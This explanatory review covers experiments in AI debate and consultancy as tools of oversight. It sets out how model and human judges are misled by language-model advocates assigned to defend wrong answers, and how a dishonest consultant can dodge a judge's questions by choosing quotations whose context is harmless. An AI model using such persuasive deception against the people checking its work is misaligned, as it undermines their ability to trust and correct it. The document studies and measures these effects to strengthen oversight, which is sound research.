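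Consultancy can therefore look safe just because the consultant is a poor liar. GPT-4's training rewarded honesty, and Michael and colleagues suspected that this made it worse at defending false answers. The judges' 80% accuracy with GPT-4 as consultant is weak evidence of how they would do with a model that lies as well as a student debater. Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern when human judges consulted two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. Switching from an honest to a dishonest consultant lowered the judges' accuracy less than it had with GPT-4-Turbo.

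### Why pooling helps people more than models

Taking a majority of several verdicts helped human judges in consultancy but slightly hurt GPT-4-Turbo. This may be because a majority vote amplifies whichever way a judge already leans. If a judge sides with a consultant with probability p each time, and the verdicts are independent, the majority of three verdicts sides with the consultant with probability 3p² − 2p³. This is larger than p when p is above one half and smaller when p is below one half.

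Take a judge with h at 90% and d at 40%. Pooling three verdicts raises h to 97% and lowers d to 35%, so accuracy goes from 75% to 81%. Now let d be 70% instead. Pooling raises h to 97% as before, but it also raises d to 78%, and accuracy slips from 60% to 59.4%. (Real questions vary in difficulty, so these numbers are only illustrative.)

Dishonest consultants usually failed to persuade the human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues, but the strongest ones usually persuaded the GPT-4-Turbo judge. The human judges were 78% accurate in consultancy, which is possible only if dishonest consultants won no more than 44% of the time. The GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, counting both honest and dishonest ones, so it must have believed the dishonest ones more than 80% of the time.

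The human pools had a second advantage. Khan and colleagues combined all the verdicts on a question, between four and eight for each protocol. For each verdict, they had tossed a coin to decide which answer the consultant would defend, so a typical pool mixed judges who had heard a case for the correct answer with judges who had heard a case for the wrong one. The gain from pooling human verdicts in consultancy may come as much from this mix as from individual mistakes cancelling out.

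## Whether a judge does better with no advocate at all

A judge can do much better with debate than with consultancy and still do worse than they would have by answering alone.

Let u be the accuracy of the unassisted judge. With h and d again standing for how often the judge sides with honest and dishonest consultants, accuracy in consultancy is ½ + (h − d)/2. Consultancy therefore helps only if:

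h − d > 2u − 1

If the judge can only guess, u is 50% and the right-hand side is zero, so consultancy helps as long as honest consultants win even slightly more often than dishonest ones. If u is 85%, h has to exceed d by more than 70 points. Even if every honest consultant won, the dishonest ones would have to lose more than 70% of the time.

A consultant can raise a knowledgeable judge's accuracy only a little but can lower it a lot. Out of 100 questions, a judge who is 85% accurate gets 15 wrong. An honest consultant could correct at most those 15, whereas a dishonest one could mislead the judge on up to 85 others.

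### Why the task matters

On a hidden-text task, the judge starts with almost no evidence, and even a consultant arguing for the wrong answer has to reveal some. The consultant who argued that Pruett was covering up a theft had to quote something, and the best available lines were about banknotes and missing tins. If the quotations for the wrong answer tend to be a little weaker than those for the right one, the judge can do better than guessing. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, even the easily persuaded GPT-4-Turbo judge was more accurate with a consultant (54%) than without one (48%), and human judges gained more.

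On a visible-problem task, the judge already has everything an advocate could quote. An honest advocate may still supply a missing fact or a step of reasoning. But the judge needs much the same skill to tell a valid step from an invalid one as to solve the problem. If the judge lacks that skill, the advocate mostly adds pressure to accept an answer that the judge might otherwise have rejected.

### Nine tasks and four judges

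Kenton and colleagues compared consultancy and debate with an unassisted judge on 128 questions from each of nine datasets. They gave each question one correct and one incorrect answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the consultant and both debaters. The judges were Gemma 7B, the weakest; GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which were about equally good; and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

Three of the tasks had hidden texts: the QuALITY stories, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and very hard science questions for which the advocates could read an expert's explanation. Five were visible problems:

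- the same science questions without the explanation
- exam questions from many subjects
- questions that tempt people to repeat common falsehoods
- school arithmetic, where the judge chose between two short programs
- logic puzzles, where the judge chose between two chains of reasoning

The ninth task consisted of college-level questions about images, which the judge could also see.

Both protocols ran for three rounds, with speeches limited to 150 words. The judge could question the consultant between rounds, but not the debaters. The debaters wrote four drafts of each speech and used the most persuasive one, though judges were about as accurate when the debaters wrote only one draft.

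Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. The comparison between debate and the unassisted judge was much less consistent:

| Judge | Hidden texts | Visible problems | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better with debate | Worse with debate | Cannot see images |
| GPT-3.5 | Better with debate | Better with debate (p = 0.037) | Cannot see images |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better with debate | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | Version used cannot see images |
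| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better with debate | Worse with debate | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

When the task involved a hidden text, every judge did best if it was allowed to read the text. Debate made up for only part of what the judge missed by not reading it.

On visible problems, the only gain was GPT-3.5's, and the evidence for it is weak. With four judges, any of the four results could have fallen below 0.05 by chance, and a p-value of 0.037 would not be significant after a standard correction for that.

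Gemini 1.5 Pro judged debates between copies of itself, so the debaters knew nothing that it didn't. Debate lowered its accuracy, so the arguments for wrong answers must have misled it more than the arguments for correct answers helped. Gemma 7B was presumably too weak to follow the arguments. Kenton and colleagues considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because they were weaker than the debaters but not by too much. For those two, debate on visible problems improved accuracy little or not at all.

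The judge's mistakes on the logic puzzles suggest why. The researchers read 12 debates in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong chain of reasoning. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error of its own, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw.

Consultancy did even worse than debate, so where debate was worse than having no advocate, the judge would have done best alone. Kenton and colleagues state that consultancy was significantly worse than both debate and the unassisted judge on the image questions, but they report in the appendix that the difference between debate and consultancy did not have a low p-value. Because the ranking on images comes from one task of 128 questions and one judge, it is best treated as tentative.

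These results may underestimate what a model judge could do. Developers train and test models mainly on answering questions directly, and Kenton and colleagues suspected that judging a debate was unfamiliar to their judges. Some training in judging debates might help. Honesty training may also have held back the dishonest advocates, and without it consultancy would probably look worse.

### Claims about COVID-19

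People often come to a question with opinions, which a model reading a logic puzzle doesn't have. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. They screened 650 people and chose 68, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with skeptical ones. The advocates were copies of GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources. There were 121 claims, with labels that experts had checked against journal articles. (The researchers also tried claims about climate change, but only with model judges.)

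This task falls between those where the judge cannot see the text under dispute and those where the judge can see the whole problem. The advocates had sources that the judges lacked, but the judges already knew something about the pandemic from living through it. Each judge answered before hearing from any advocate, questioned the advocates over three rounds, and then answered again. The first answers give the unassisted score.

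Judges' accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancies and from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates. Judges therefore did better with a debate than alone, but no better with a consultant. The drop in consultancies is far too small to distinguish from chance.

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptical ones. Those are differences in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. They don't measure how much judges improved over their first answers:

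| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate improved both groups by about seven points. The gap between debate and consultancy is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them worse, while it improved skeptical judges. The text gives a p-value of 0.2 for the 4.7-point gap, but a figure caption gives a p-value below 0.01. The value in the text must be closer to correct, since a gap of that size could easily arise by chance in samples of about 220 sessions.

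Skeptical judges were nearly as accurate as mainstream judges to begin with. Judges can't tell from a general opinion about the pandemic whether a specific claim is true, such as whether a homemade mask filters aerosols as well as a surgical one. Someone who believes in masks might get that wrong because of that belief.

Rahman and colleagues also split the consultancies by whether the consultant agreed with the judge's first answer. When the consultant disagreed, judges switched to the consultant's answer about 60% of the time, which seems at odds with the paper's statement that disagreement often triggered resistance. When the judge had been right and the consultant was wrong, mainstream judges gave up the correct answer in 60% of cases and skeptical judges in 39%. This accounts for most of the difference between the groups. Perhaps skeptical people are harder to talk out of an answer,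 but with 34 people in each group, a few unusually firm or pliable individuals could shift these figures a lot.

In consultancies, judges who started out right were more likely to abandon the right answer if they were less confident in it. Those with initial confidence below 40% abandoned it in 41% of consultancies, compared with 27% for those above 70%. In debates, the corresponding figures were 12% and 13%.

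Consultancy also made some judges surer of their mistakes. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20 points after consultancy and 10 after debate. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.335 for consultancy and 0.231 for debate. A judge who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, better than the consultancy judges.

### Unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues looked for questions on which people would have weaker opinions. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned such flights and so restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then decided that supersonic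 flight wasn't viable.

Claude Opus 4.5 played the advocates, with three speeches of up to 100 words each. The dishonest advocate had to stick to a broader false claim, in this case that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. That is hard to defend against an opponent who can bring up Concorde, so the rule may have made debate look more effective than it would if the advocate could choose its own lies. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them.

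The study used 507 responses, and each participant judged only one session. In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%. In the main debate group, it rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028).

The debate group's gain is probably inflated, because its initial accuracy was well below chance. Two other groups also read a debate and answered on their own before discussing it with other judges. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, and neither gain was statistically significant. Across all three groups, a total of 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of about ten points is a better estimate than the 16 points in the abstract.

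The flat result for consultancy comes from just 80 people. The margin of error on the change is about 14 points either way, so consultancy could have been moderately helpful or moderately harmful. The more informative evidence is how people changed their minds. The counts below come from converting the published percentages in both studies back into numbers of judgements:

| Study and protocol | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
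|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate (three groups) | 25 of 157 (16%) | 58 of 167 (35%) | 48.5% → 58.6% |

In both studies, people corrected their mistakes about as often with a consultant as with a debate, but they gave up right answers two to three times as often in consultancy. Many people who heard a consultant changed their minds, but about as many changed for the worse as for the better, so the average stayed flat.

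The judges also felt better informed. In the consultancies run by Carro and colleagues, their average confidence rose from 57% to 73% while their accuracy stayed flat. In the main debate group, average confidence rose from 58% to 68%.

Debate left plenty of room for improvement too. Final accuracy was 58.6%, not far above chance, even though the truth was a matter of public record and one of the two debaters was arguing for it. A majority vote among sets of three people who had read the same debate raised accuracy to 62.5%. Letting people discuss the debate in small groups did not improve accuracy.

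### Judges that already know most of the answers

Carro and colleagues gave the same sessions to model judges. Most of the facts were probably in the models' training data, so these judges started out far more accurate than the human judges. This makes them a good test of what happens when a judge's accuracy has a lot of room to fall.

Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy (p = 0.041) and from 85.3% to 78.9% after debate (p = 0.068). GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate (p = 0.044). The researchers did not test GPT-5.2 with a consultant, so it is unknown whether one would have misled it.

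These results rest on few changed verdicts. GPT-5.2 changed 15 of its 198 answers, 13 of them for the better. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 22 of 190 in debate, 17 of them for the worse. Each result is borderline on its own, but the two models seem to differ. Three other commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, showed no significant change.

Carro and colleagues suggested that debate works best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters, and that Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to Claude Opus 4.5 to benefit. This fits the results of Kenton and colleagues, whose strongest and weakest judges both lost accuracy on visible problems. But it doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 improved, since GPT-5.2 is newer and generally stronger than Claude Sonnet 4 and should have been even closer to the debaters. Carro and colleagues did not directly vary the gap between judge and debaters,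 and they called their explanation tentative.

The debaters' knowledge relative to the judge's may matter more than general ability. Carro and colleagues cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

The small open models did worse after a debate than they did alone. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%, and Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each lost about ten points, though those two losses were not significant. Much of the loss came from the order of the arguments, an irrelevant cue that the debate introduced. Llama was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%.

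The researchers also gave model judges false beliefs by instructing them to answer as someone who believed, for example, that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief was right 11% of the time before consultancy and 21% after it. With a true belief, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75%. Consultancy moved the judge away from its belief in both cases, so it helped only when the belief was false. Debate slightly reinforced the judge's belief. Accuracy fell from 13% to 8% with a false belief and rose from 91% to 93% with a true one, as though the judge had sided with the debater it already agreed with.

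Debate did correct some false beliefs in other models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro going from 4% to 20%. But these judges had instructions both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if they heard strong enough reasons. A judge that stuck to a false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

### When a lone advocate does harm

A judge can be good at spotting dishonest consultants and still lose accuracy by listening to them. Claude Sonnet 4 was 84.4% accurate without a consultant, so it needed a gap of about 69 points between h and d to break even. Its accuracy after consultancy was eight points lower, which implies a gap of about 53. The GPT-4-Turbo judge in the hidden-text experiments was much worse at telling honest consultants from dishonest ones, with a gap of only 8 points. But it gained six points of accuracy, because without a consultant it was guessing and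 needed no gap to break even.

The people judging COVID-19 claims sided with honest consultants 84% of the time and with dishonest ones 63% of the time. That gap of 21 points was just short of the 23 they needed to break even.

In principle, a knowledgeable judge could avoid the loss by keeping the first answer whenever it was likely to be right and deferring only when unsure. But judges would have to know which of their answers are reliable. They could also still be misled on the questions they were unsure about, where people in the COVID-19 study were most likely to give up a correct answer.

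The coin toss matters as well. Suppose consultants were right a share r of the time and the people in the COVID-19 study responded to them exactly as before. Their accuracy would be:

0.84r + 0.37(1 − r)

Judges would match their unassisted accuracy of 61.4% if consultants were right about 52% of the time. With consultants who were right 80% of the time, judges would reach about 75%, well above their accuracy alone but below the 80% they would get by always agreeing with the consultant. The 75% estimate may be too high, because Kenton and colleagues found that judges caught fewer wrong answers when the consultant had chosen the answer than when the experimenters had assigned it.

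## Whether the judge's questions can replace an opponent

A judge who hears only one advocate can still ask questions. To recover a passage that the consultant has left out, the judge must suspect that something is missing, guess what or where it is, ask for it, and recognize an evasive reply. A failure at any step leaves the passage hidden. If the judge managed each step 80% of the time, all four would succeed only 41% of the time. (The 80% is made up.)

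In a debate, the opponent has read the story, knows where the passage is and wants the judge to see it. The judge only has to read it and understand why it matters. In the Pruett example, the judge had no reason to ask about a card game, but the opponent could quote the passage that mentions it.

Questions are not much use if the judge has to guess what to ask about. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, stories averaged 27,700 characters and a consultant could quote at most 500 per speech, so four speeches could reveal about 7% of a story. Their judges found human consultancies considerably harder than human debates because they couldn't tell whether the consultant was lying or hiding something. Of the 16 judges who replied to a survey by Khan and colleagues, 12 also found debates easier.

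### What each question cost

Under the scoring rule described earlier, log₂(p) − 0.05t, each extra round lowers the judge's score by 0.05 points. A judge who stops at 50% scores −1, so one more round is worthwhile only if the judge can expect to end up at least 63% sure of one answer or the other. A well-calibrated judge who is 63% sure scores −0.95 on average, which the deduction lowers to −1.

Michael and colleagues also measured how much judges learned, in bits. The gain in a session is log₂ of the ratio of the judge's final probability on the correct answer to the initial one. A judge who goes from 50% to 100% gains one bit, and a judge who falls from 50% to 25% loses one.

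| Setting | Rounds | New quotation per round | Bits per round | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 2.7 | 362 characters | 0.09 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 4.0 | 402 characters | 0.01 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 3.8 | 127 characters | 0.00 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 4.2 | 169 characters | 0.01 | −1.16 |

An average human debate gave the judge about 0.24 bits, at 0.09 bits per round, which is equivalent to raising the judge's confidence in the correct answer from 50% to 59%. An average human consultancy gave about 0.04 bits, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 51%.

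These figures look odd beside the judges' 74% accuracy in human consultancies, but confident mistakes can account for them. Suppose a judge always goes from 50% to 90% for one of the answers. Each correct verdict gains 0.85 bits and each mistake loses 2.32. If 74% of the verdicts are correct, the average gain is:

0.74 × 0.85 − 0.26 × 2.32 ≈ 0.03 bits

Spread over four rounds, that is about 0.01 bits per round, as in the table.

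An opponent does not always help the judge, since the GPT-4 debates brought no improvement on this measure. An opponent who quotes little and often repeats itself is not much better than the judge at finding the gap.

### An interrogation that worked

Michael and colleagues printed one long consultancy in which a careful judge beat a dishonest human consultant. It was about the story *Muck Man*, in which a convict named Asa Graybar agrees to become a changeling, someone whose body doctors have altered to suit another planet. The judge had to identify the primary benefit of becoming one. The correct answer was efficient labor and reduced prison sentences, but the consultant had to argue for superhuman powers.

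The judge initially gave the correct answer a 55% probability, then lowered it to 40% after the first speech. The table shows the judge's belief from that point on.

| What the judge asked for | What the consultant supplied | Belief in the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| The case for the other answer | An admission that Asa wanted a shorter sentence, described as a secondary benefit | 40% → 50% |
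| Examples of superhuman powers | Quotations about gliding and jumping | 50% → 30% |
| The text just before one of those quotations | A line in which Asa asks a doctor which changelings he has orders for | 30% → 45% |
| Whether people want to become changelings, and whether non-prisoners do | An assurance that it is always voluntary | 45% → 25% |
| The text between two earlier quotations | The law that lets convicts trade prison time for work as changelings | 25% → 35% |
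| The rest of that text, by word number | All of the important part except seven words | 35% → 60% |
| The missing words | "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling" | 60% → 90% |

Open questions about powers or motives let the consultant choose a convenient answer, and the judge moved toward the wrong conclusion. Each request for a specific piece of text moved the judge toward the right conclusion. Matching each change in belief to one request is approximate, because the judge usually asked for several things at once.

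A judge learns little when a consultant who is asked for contrary evidence says there is none. A request for words 852 to 859 is harder to evade, because the consultant can't deny that they exist. An honest consultant has no reason to withhold them, so leaving them out twice would have looked very suspicious. The judge could tell which words were missing because the interface showed each quotation's position in the story.

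Before finishing, the judge set out the whole case for the other answer and asked the consultant to respond. The reply did not change the judge's mind.

The judge had gone on nine times. With 90% on the correct answer, the score was:

log₂(0.9) − 0.05 × 9 = −0.15 − 0.45 = −0.60

Stopping after the fifth speech, with only 25% on the correct answer, would have scored −2.25. The four extra rounds carried a penalty of 0.20 points, but the judge gained more than that from them. The judge in *The Cool War*, who chose to continue eleven times and ended with 40% on the correct answer, scored −1.87.

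Michael and colleagues called the success in *Muck Man* atypical. It happened partly because the consultant carelessly quoted half a sentence about the advantages of changeling bodies when the next sentence was damaging.

### Whether the same tactic would have worked elsewhere

The judge in *The Cool War* could have won the same way. The word numbers in the transcripts show that the Cubans' invoice lands on the car seat fewer than 30 words before a line the consultant quoted, and that their complaint about being framed begins about 20 words after another.

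That is easy to see afterwards, but the consultant had quoted from many parts of the story, and the judge had no way to know at the time which quotations sat next to something important. Extending one quotation by 30 words in each direction takes about 260 characters, so with a limit of 500 characters per speech, the judge could check fewer than two per round.

Dishonest consultants can also adapt. If judges routinely ask for the surrounding text, consultants will quote from places where that text is harmless. They may have to give up their best quotations, which would help the judge somewhat, but the judge would no longer find the damaging passage by asking for the surrounding text.

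Participants suggested asking for randomly chosen parts of the story as well. In complexity theory, verifiers can use random challenges to catch a lone prover in a lie. But the decisive evidence in a story may be a single line, which a random request will almost certainly miss.

### Asking the consultant to argue the other side

The most natural question for a judge to ask is what the strongest evidence for the other answer would be. Participants were doubtful about this question in their feedback sessions, but said only that it "might not work" on a human consultant. Three of the printed transcripts include some version of the question.

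In *Muck Man*, the judge's questioning produced a useful admission and moved the judge 10 points toward the right answer. In the human consultancy on *The Cool War*, the dishonest consultant's reply about the Cubans' arrest moved the judge 20 points toward the wrong answer.

In the third transcript, GPT-4 is an honest consultant on *The Cool War*. The judge told it to pretend to be a debater for the wrong answer and to give all the evidence. GPT-4 quoted Pashkov's remark about favoring disturbances near the United States, then said that this reading was less consistent with the rest of the story. The judge stayed at 50%, which was reasonable because an honest consultant and a dishonest one had both responded to much the same request with one piece of contrary evidence and a reason to discount it.

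That judge reached 99% confidence in the correct answer after one more exchange. But the new quotations were about Pashkov impersonating the colonel and smuggling a writer to Stockholm. None of them showed him framing the Cubans, and GPT-4 never mentioned the invoice. The judge was lucky that the consultant was honest. A correct verdict after questioning therefore doesn't prove that the questions found the evidence.

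Participants had two suggestions for making the question harder to dodge. The first was to ask for evidence that *disproves* the other answer, because "it's not in the story" is then a poor reply. The second was to describe how the other answer might be true and let the consultant attack it. The consultant, honest or not, then has to look for specific evidence, and a liar has more chances to slip up. Both suggestions seem sensible, but they are the impressions of people who had practiced the game, and Michael and colleagues didn't measure whether judges who used one tactic did better than judges who used another.

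### Who asks the questions

Khan and colleagues called a protocol static when the human judge read a finished transcript, and interactive when the judge questioned the advocates live.

Judges were as accurate in the static debates, which had no questions, as in the debates with questions, so the judge's questions did not improve accuracy. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since questions let a judge steer the debate toward whatever is still unclear. Model judges did slightly worse when GPT-4-Turbo questioned the debaters.

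Michael and colleagues instead got the impression from their pilot debates that a judge's questions help. When the judge stayed silent and the debaters decided when to stop, debaters kept repeating the same points, judges were left with basic confusions, and honest debaters often stopped too early because they overestimated how convincing they had been. Some of those problems can't arise in a debate with exactly three rounds, which may be why questions made no difference in Khan and colleagues' study.

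The "static" version of consultancy is misleadingly named, because it also included questions. GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant, and the human judge then read the exchange. Comparing this version with the interactive one therefore tests whether people ask better questions than GPT-4-Turbo does. Khan and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. But because both versions included questions, the experiment can't show how much the questions helped the judge.

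### More rounds of questioning

A separate experiment by Khan and colleagues comes closer. They extended both protocols to as many as six rounds on 400 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the advocate and models as judges. Extra rounds improved accuracy in consultancy but not in debate, where GPT-3.5-Turbo became a significantly worse judge after the second round.

Consultants became less persuasive with more rounds, whichever answer they were defending. In the earlier notation, h and d both fell, so accuracy can have risen only because d fell further. For example, if h drops from 96% to 90% and d drops from 90% to 80%, accuracy rises from 53% to 55%. (These numbers are made up.)

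Khan and colleagues suspected that asking questions made the judge less inclined to agree with the consultant. The fall in h supports this. If the questions had mainly drawn out hidden evidence, honest consultants should have become at least as convincing as before. Instead, the judge seems to have grown more skeptical of all consultants, and slightly more so of dishonest ones.

Each extra round also gave the consultant another speech of up to 300 words, with more quotations. That extra material, rather than the questions, could explain most of the gain. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would need to have consultants speak for the same number of rounds without questions.

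### Tests on other tasks

Kenton and colleagues reported that changing the number of turns had little effect on their results. This needn't contradict the finding on consultancy, because in six of their nine tasks nothing was hidden from the judge, so there was no missing passage for questions to bring out.

The most recent evidence, from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), is thin. The consultant in this study argues for its own solution to a programming problem or visual logic puzzle. In preliminary experiments with Qwen3.5-122B, letting the judge ask questions between rounds had no significant effect on accuracy, so the main study left questions out. The paper gives no sample size or estimate for this result, so readers cannot rule out a modest benefit.

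The main study found that the judge did better with a critic, a second model that inspects the solution and reports whether it agrees. With Qwen3.5-122B as both solver and critic, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 14 points, depending on the prompt. The score is the average of the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones. In this setting, at least, a second model that could find the error helped the judge more than being able to question the first.

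People who already know something about a topic may not gain much from asking questions either. The judges of COVID-19 claims also questioned their consultants and ended up no more accurate than before.

Judges might do better if they were better trained to ask questions, but the training in these studies has so far focused on the verdict. Khan and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from the human debates that Michael and colleagues had collected. They removed the judges' final comments because these often revealed which way the judge was leaning. Training the model to predict the correct answer made it more accurate, but they did not train it to ask questions.

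*Muck Man* suggests first trying a simple instruction that tells the judge to ask for the text on either side of each important quotation. In a fair test, the consultants would also have to know about the instruction. Otherwise the test would measure only how well the tactic works on consultants who aren't expecting it.

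## What a second advocate adds

A second advocate can help the judge by presenting evidence for the other answer, giving the judge two cases to compare, and allowing each advocate to rebut the other's claims. In the story of Pruett and the radio, the evidence for the other answer is his warning that the missing woman will die if the company calls the crew home. By comparing the cases, the judge can notice that this warning explains why someone would smash a radio, while the banknotes don't. The card game comes out only through rebuttal, because the honest advocate has no reason to mention it until the opponent brings up the banknotes.

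### Between consultancy and debate

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* separated these contributions with two protocols between consultancy and debate. In ensembled consultancy, two consultants argue for opposite answers, the judge scores each consultancy separately, and the experimenter averages the scores. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together and gives one verdict, but neither consultant sees what the other wrote. In debate, by contrast, each advocate reads the opponent's opening speech before writing a second one.

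The advocates were fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and the judge was the fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo described earlier. The experiment used 433 hidden-text questions. A question counted as easy if an early version of the debater chose the correct answer when asked to pick one to defend.

| Protocol | What it adds | All questions | Easy (66%) | Hard (34%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
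| Ensembled consultancy | Evidence for the other answer | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | Side-by-side comparison | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | Rebuttal, and advocates trained to debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate was nine points more accurate than single consultancy. Seven of those points appeared without any rebuttal, and the other two came almost entirely from the hard questions.

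### How averaging cancels a judge's bias

Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.8 after hearing A's consultant, and gives B a probability of 0.7 after hearing B's. The judge has agreed with both, so one of the two verdicts must be wrong. But 0.7 for B is 0.3 for A, and the average for A is:

(0.8 + 0.3)/2 = 0.55

More generally, let p be the probability of A given the evidence, and let b be the extra probability the judge gives to whichever answer the consultant is defending. The judge's probability for A is p + b after hearing A's consultant and p − b after hearing B's. The average of the two is p, so the bias cancels. In the example, p is 0.55 and b is 0.25.

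This also works when b is negative. A judge who is too skeptical might give an honest consultant's answer 0.45 and a dishonest consultant's answer 0.30, rejecting both. The average for the correct answer is (0.45 + (1 − 0.30))/2 = 0.575, which gives the right verdict. Excess skepticism may have mattered more here than excess agreement, because the fine-tuned judge was skeptical of the less trained consultants.

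After averaging, the result depends only on which consultant the judge found more convincing. If the judge gives 0.8 to Pruett's warning after hearing one consultant and 0.8 to the banknotes after hearing the other, the average is 0.5, which favors neither answer. Reading the two cases together might break the tie.

### Why rebuttal can't take credit for the last two points

All three forms of consultancy used the same consultants, which had learned to persuade a judge with no opponent present. The debaters had learned to win debates, which led them to quote more of the story. Their two-point advantage over double consultancy could therefore come from better opening speeches rather than from rebuttal.

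The experimenters tested this by training additional models to give only one speech. In a one-turn debate, both debaters write at the same time, so neither can rebut the other, and the judge sees the same format as in double consultancy. At the start of this training, the judge was equally accurate with debaters and consultants. From about halfway through, it was more accurate with every version of the debaters than with any version of the consultants. Rebuttal therefore can't explain the difference.

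If the second speeches had contained useful rebuttals, judges should also have done better with two-turn debates than with one-turn debates, and they didn't.

Some of the second speeches only looked like rebuttals. In one printed debate, the debaters argue over whether a family is travelling as missionaries or to make money. In the same round, one says the other has misinterpreted Grampa's words and is told in reply that he has misinterpreted Reba's. A judge who can't read the story learns little from two matching accusations. The experimenters couldn't tell whether the debaters didn't refute each other or the judge didn't use their refutations. Either way, we can't learn from a small model's weak rebuttals how useful good ones would be.

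### A critic who is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues used stronger models and problems the judge could see. A proposer writes and defends a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge decides whether it is correct. The proposer and critic are copies of the same model. Neither has to defend an assigned answer, and both can win if the critic rightly agrees. The researchers compared this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic.

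The tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems and the 120 puzzles in the evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to work out a rule from example grids and produce the correct output grid. The table shows how often each model could solve the problems alone and how much debate improved the judge's score over consultancy.

| Task | Proposer and critic (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain in macro-F1, in points (95% interval) |
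|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect solutions. For either kind of solution:

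F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

For incorrect solutions, a hit is an incorrect solution that the judge rejects, a miss is one that the judge accepts, and a false alarm is a correct solution that the judge rejects. For correct solutions, a hit is a correct solution that the judge accepts, a miss is one that the judge rejects, and a false alarm is an incorrect solution that the judge accepts.

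The published error rates for the larger Qwen pairing show how this works. Out of 1,000 solutions, about 737 were correct and 263 were incorrect. After consultancy, the judge accepted 160 of the incorrect solutions and rejected 35 of the correct ones:

- F1 for correct solutions = 2 × 702 / (2 × 702 + 35 + 160) ≈ 0.88
- F1 for incorrect solutions = 2 × 103 / (2 × 103 + 160 + 35) ≈ 0.51
- macro-F1 ≈ 0.70

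After debate, the judge accepted 87 incorrect solutions and rejected 34 correct ones, for a macro-F1 of about 0.83. Its accuracy rose from 80.5% to 87.9%. The 14-point gain in macro-F1 therefore corresponds to only about 7 points of accuracy, and it isn't comparable with the ten-point accuracy gains in the hidden-text experiments.

Macro-F1 is used because most of the solutions were correct. A judge who accepted everything would be 74% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.42.

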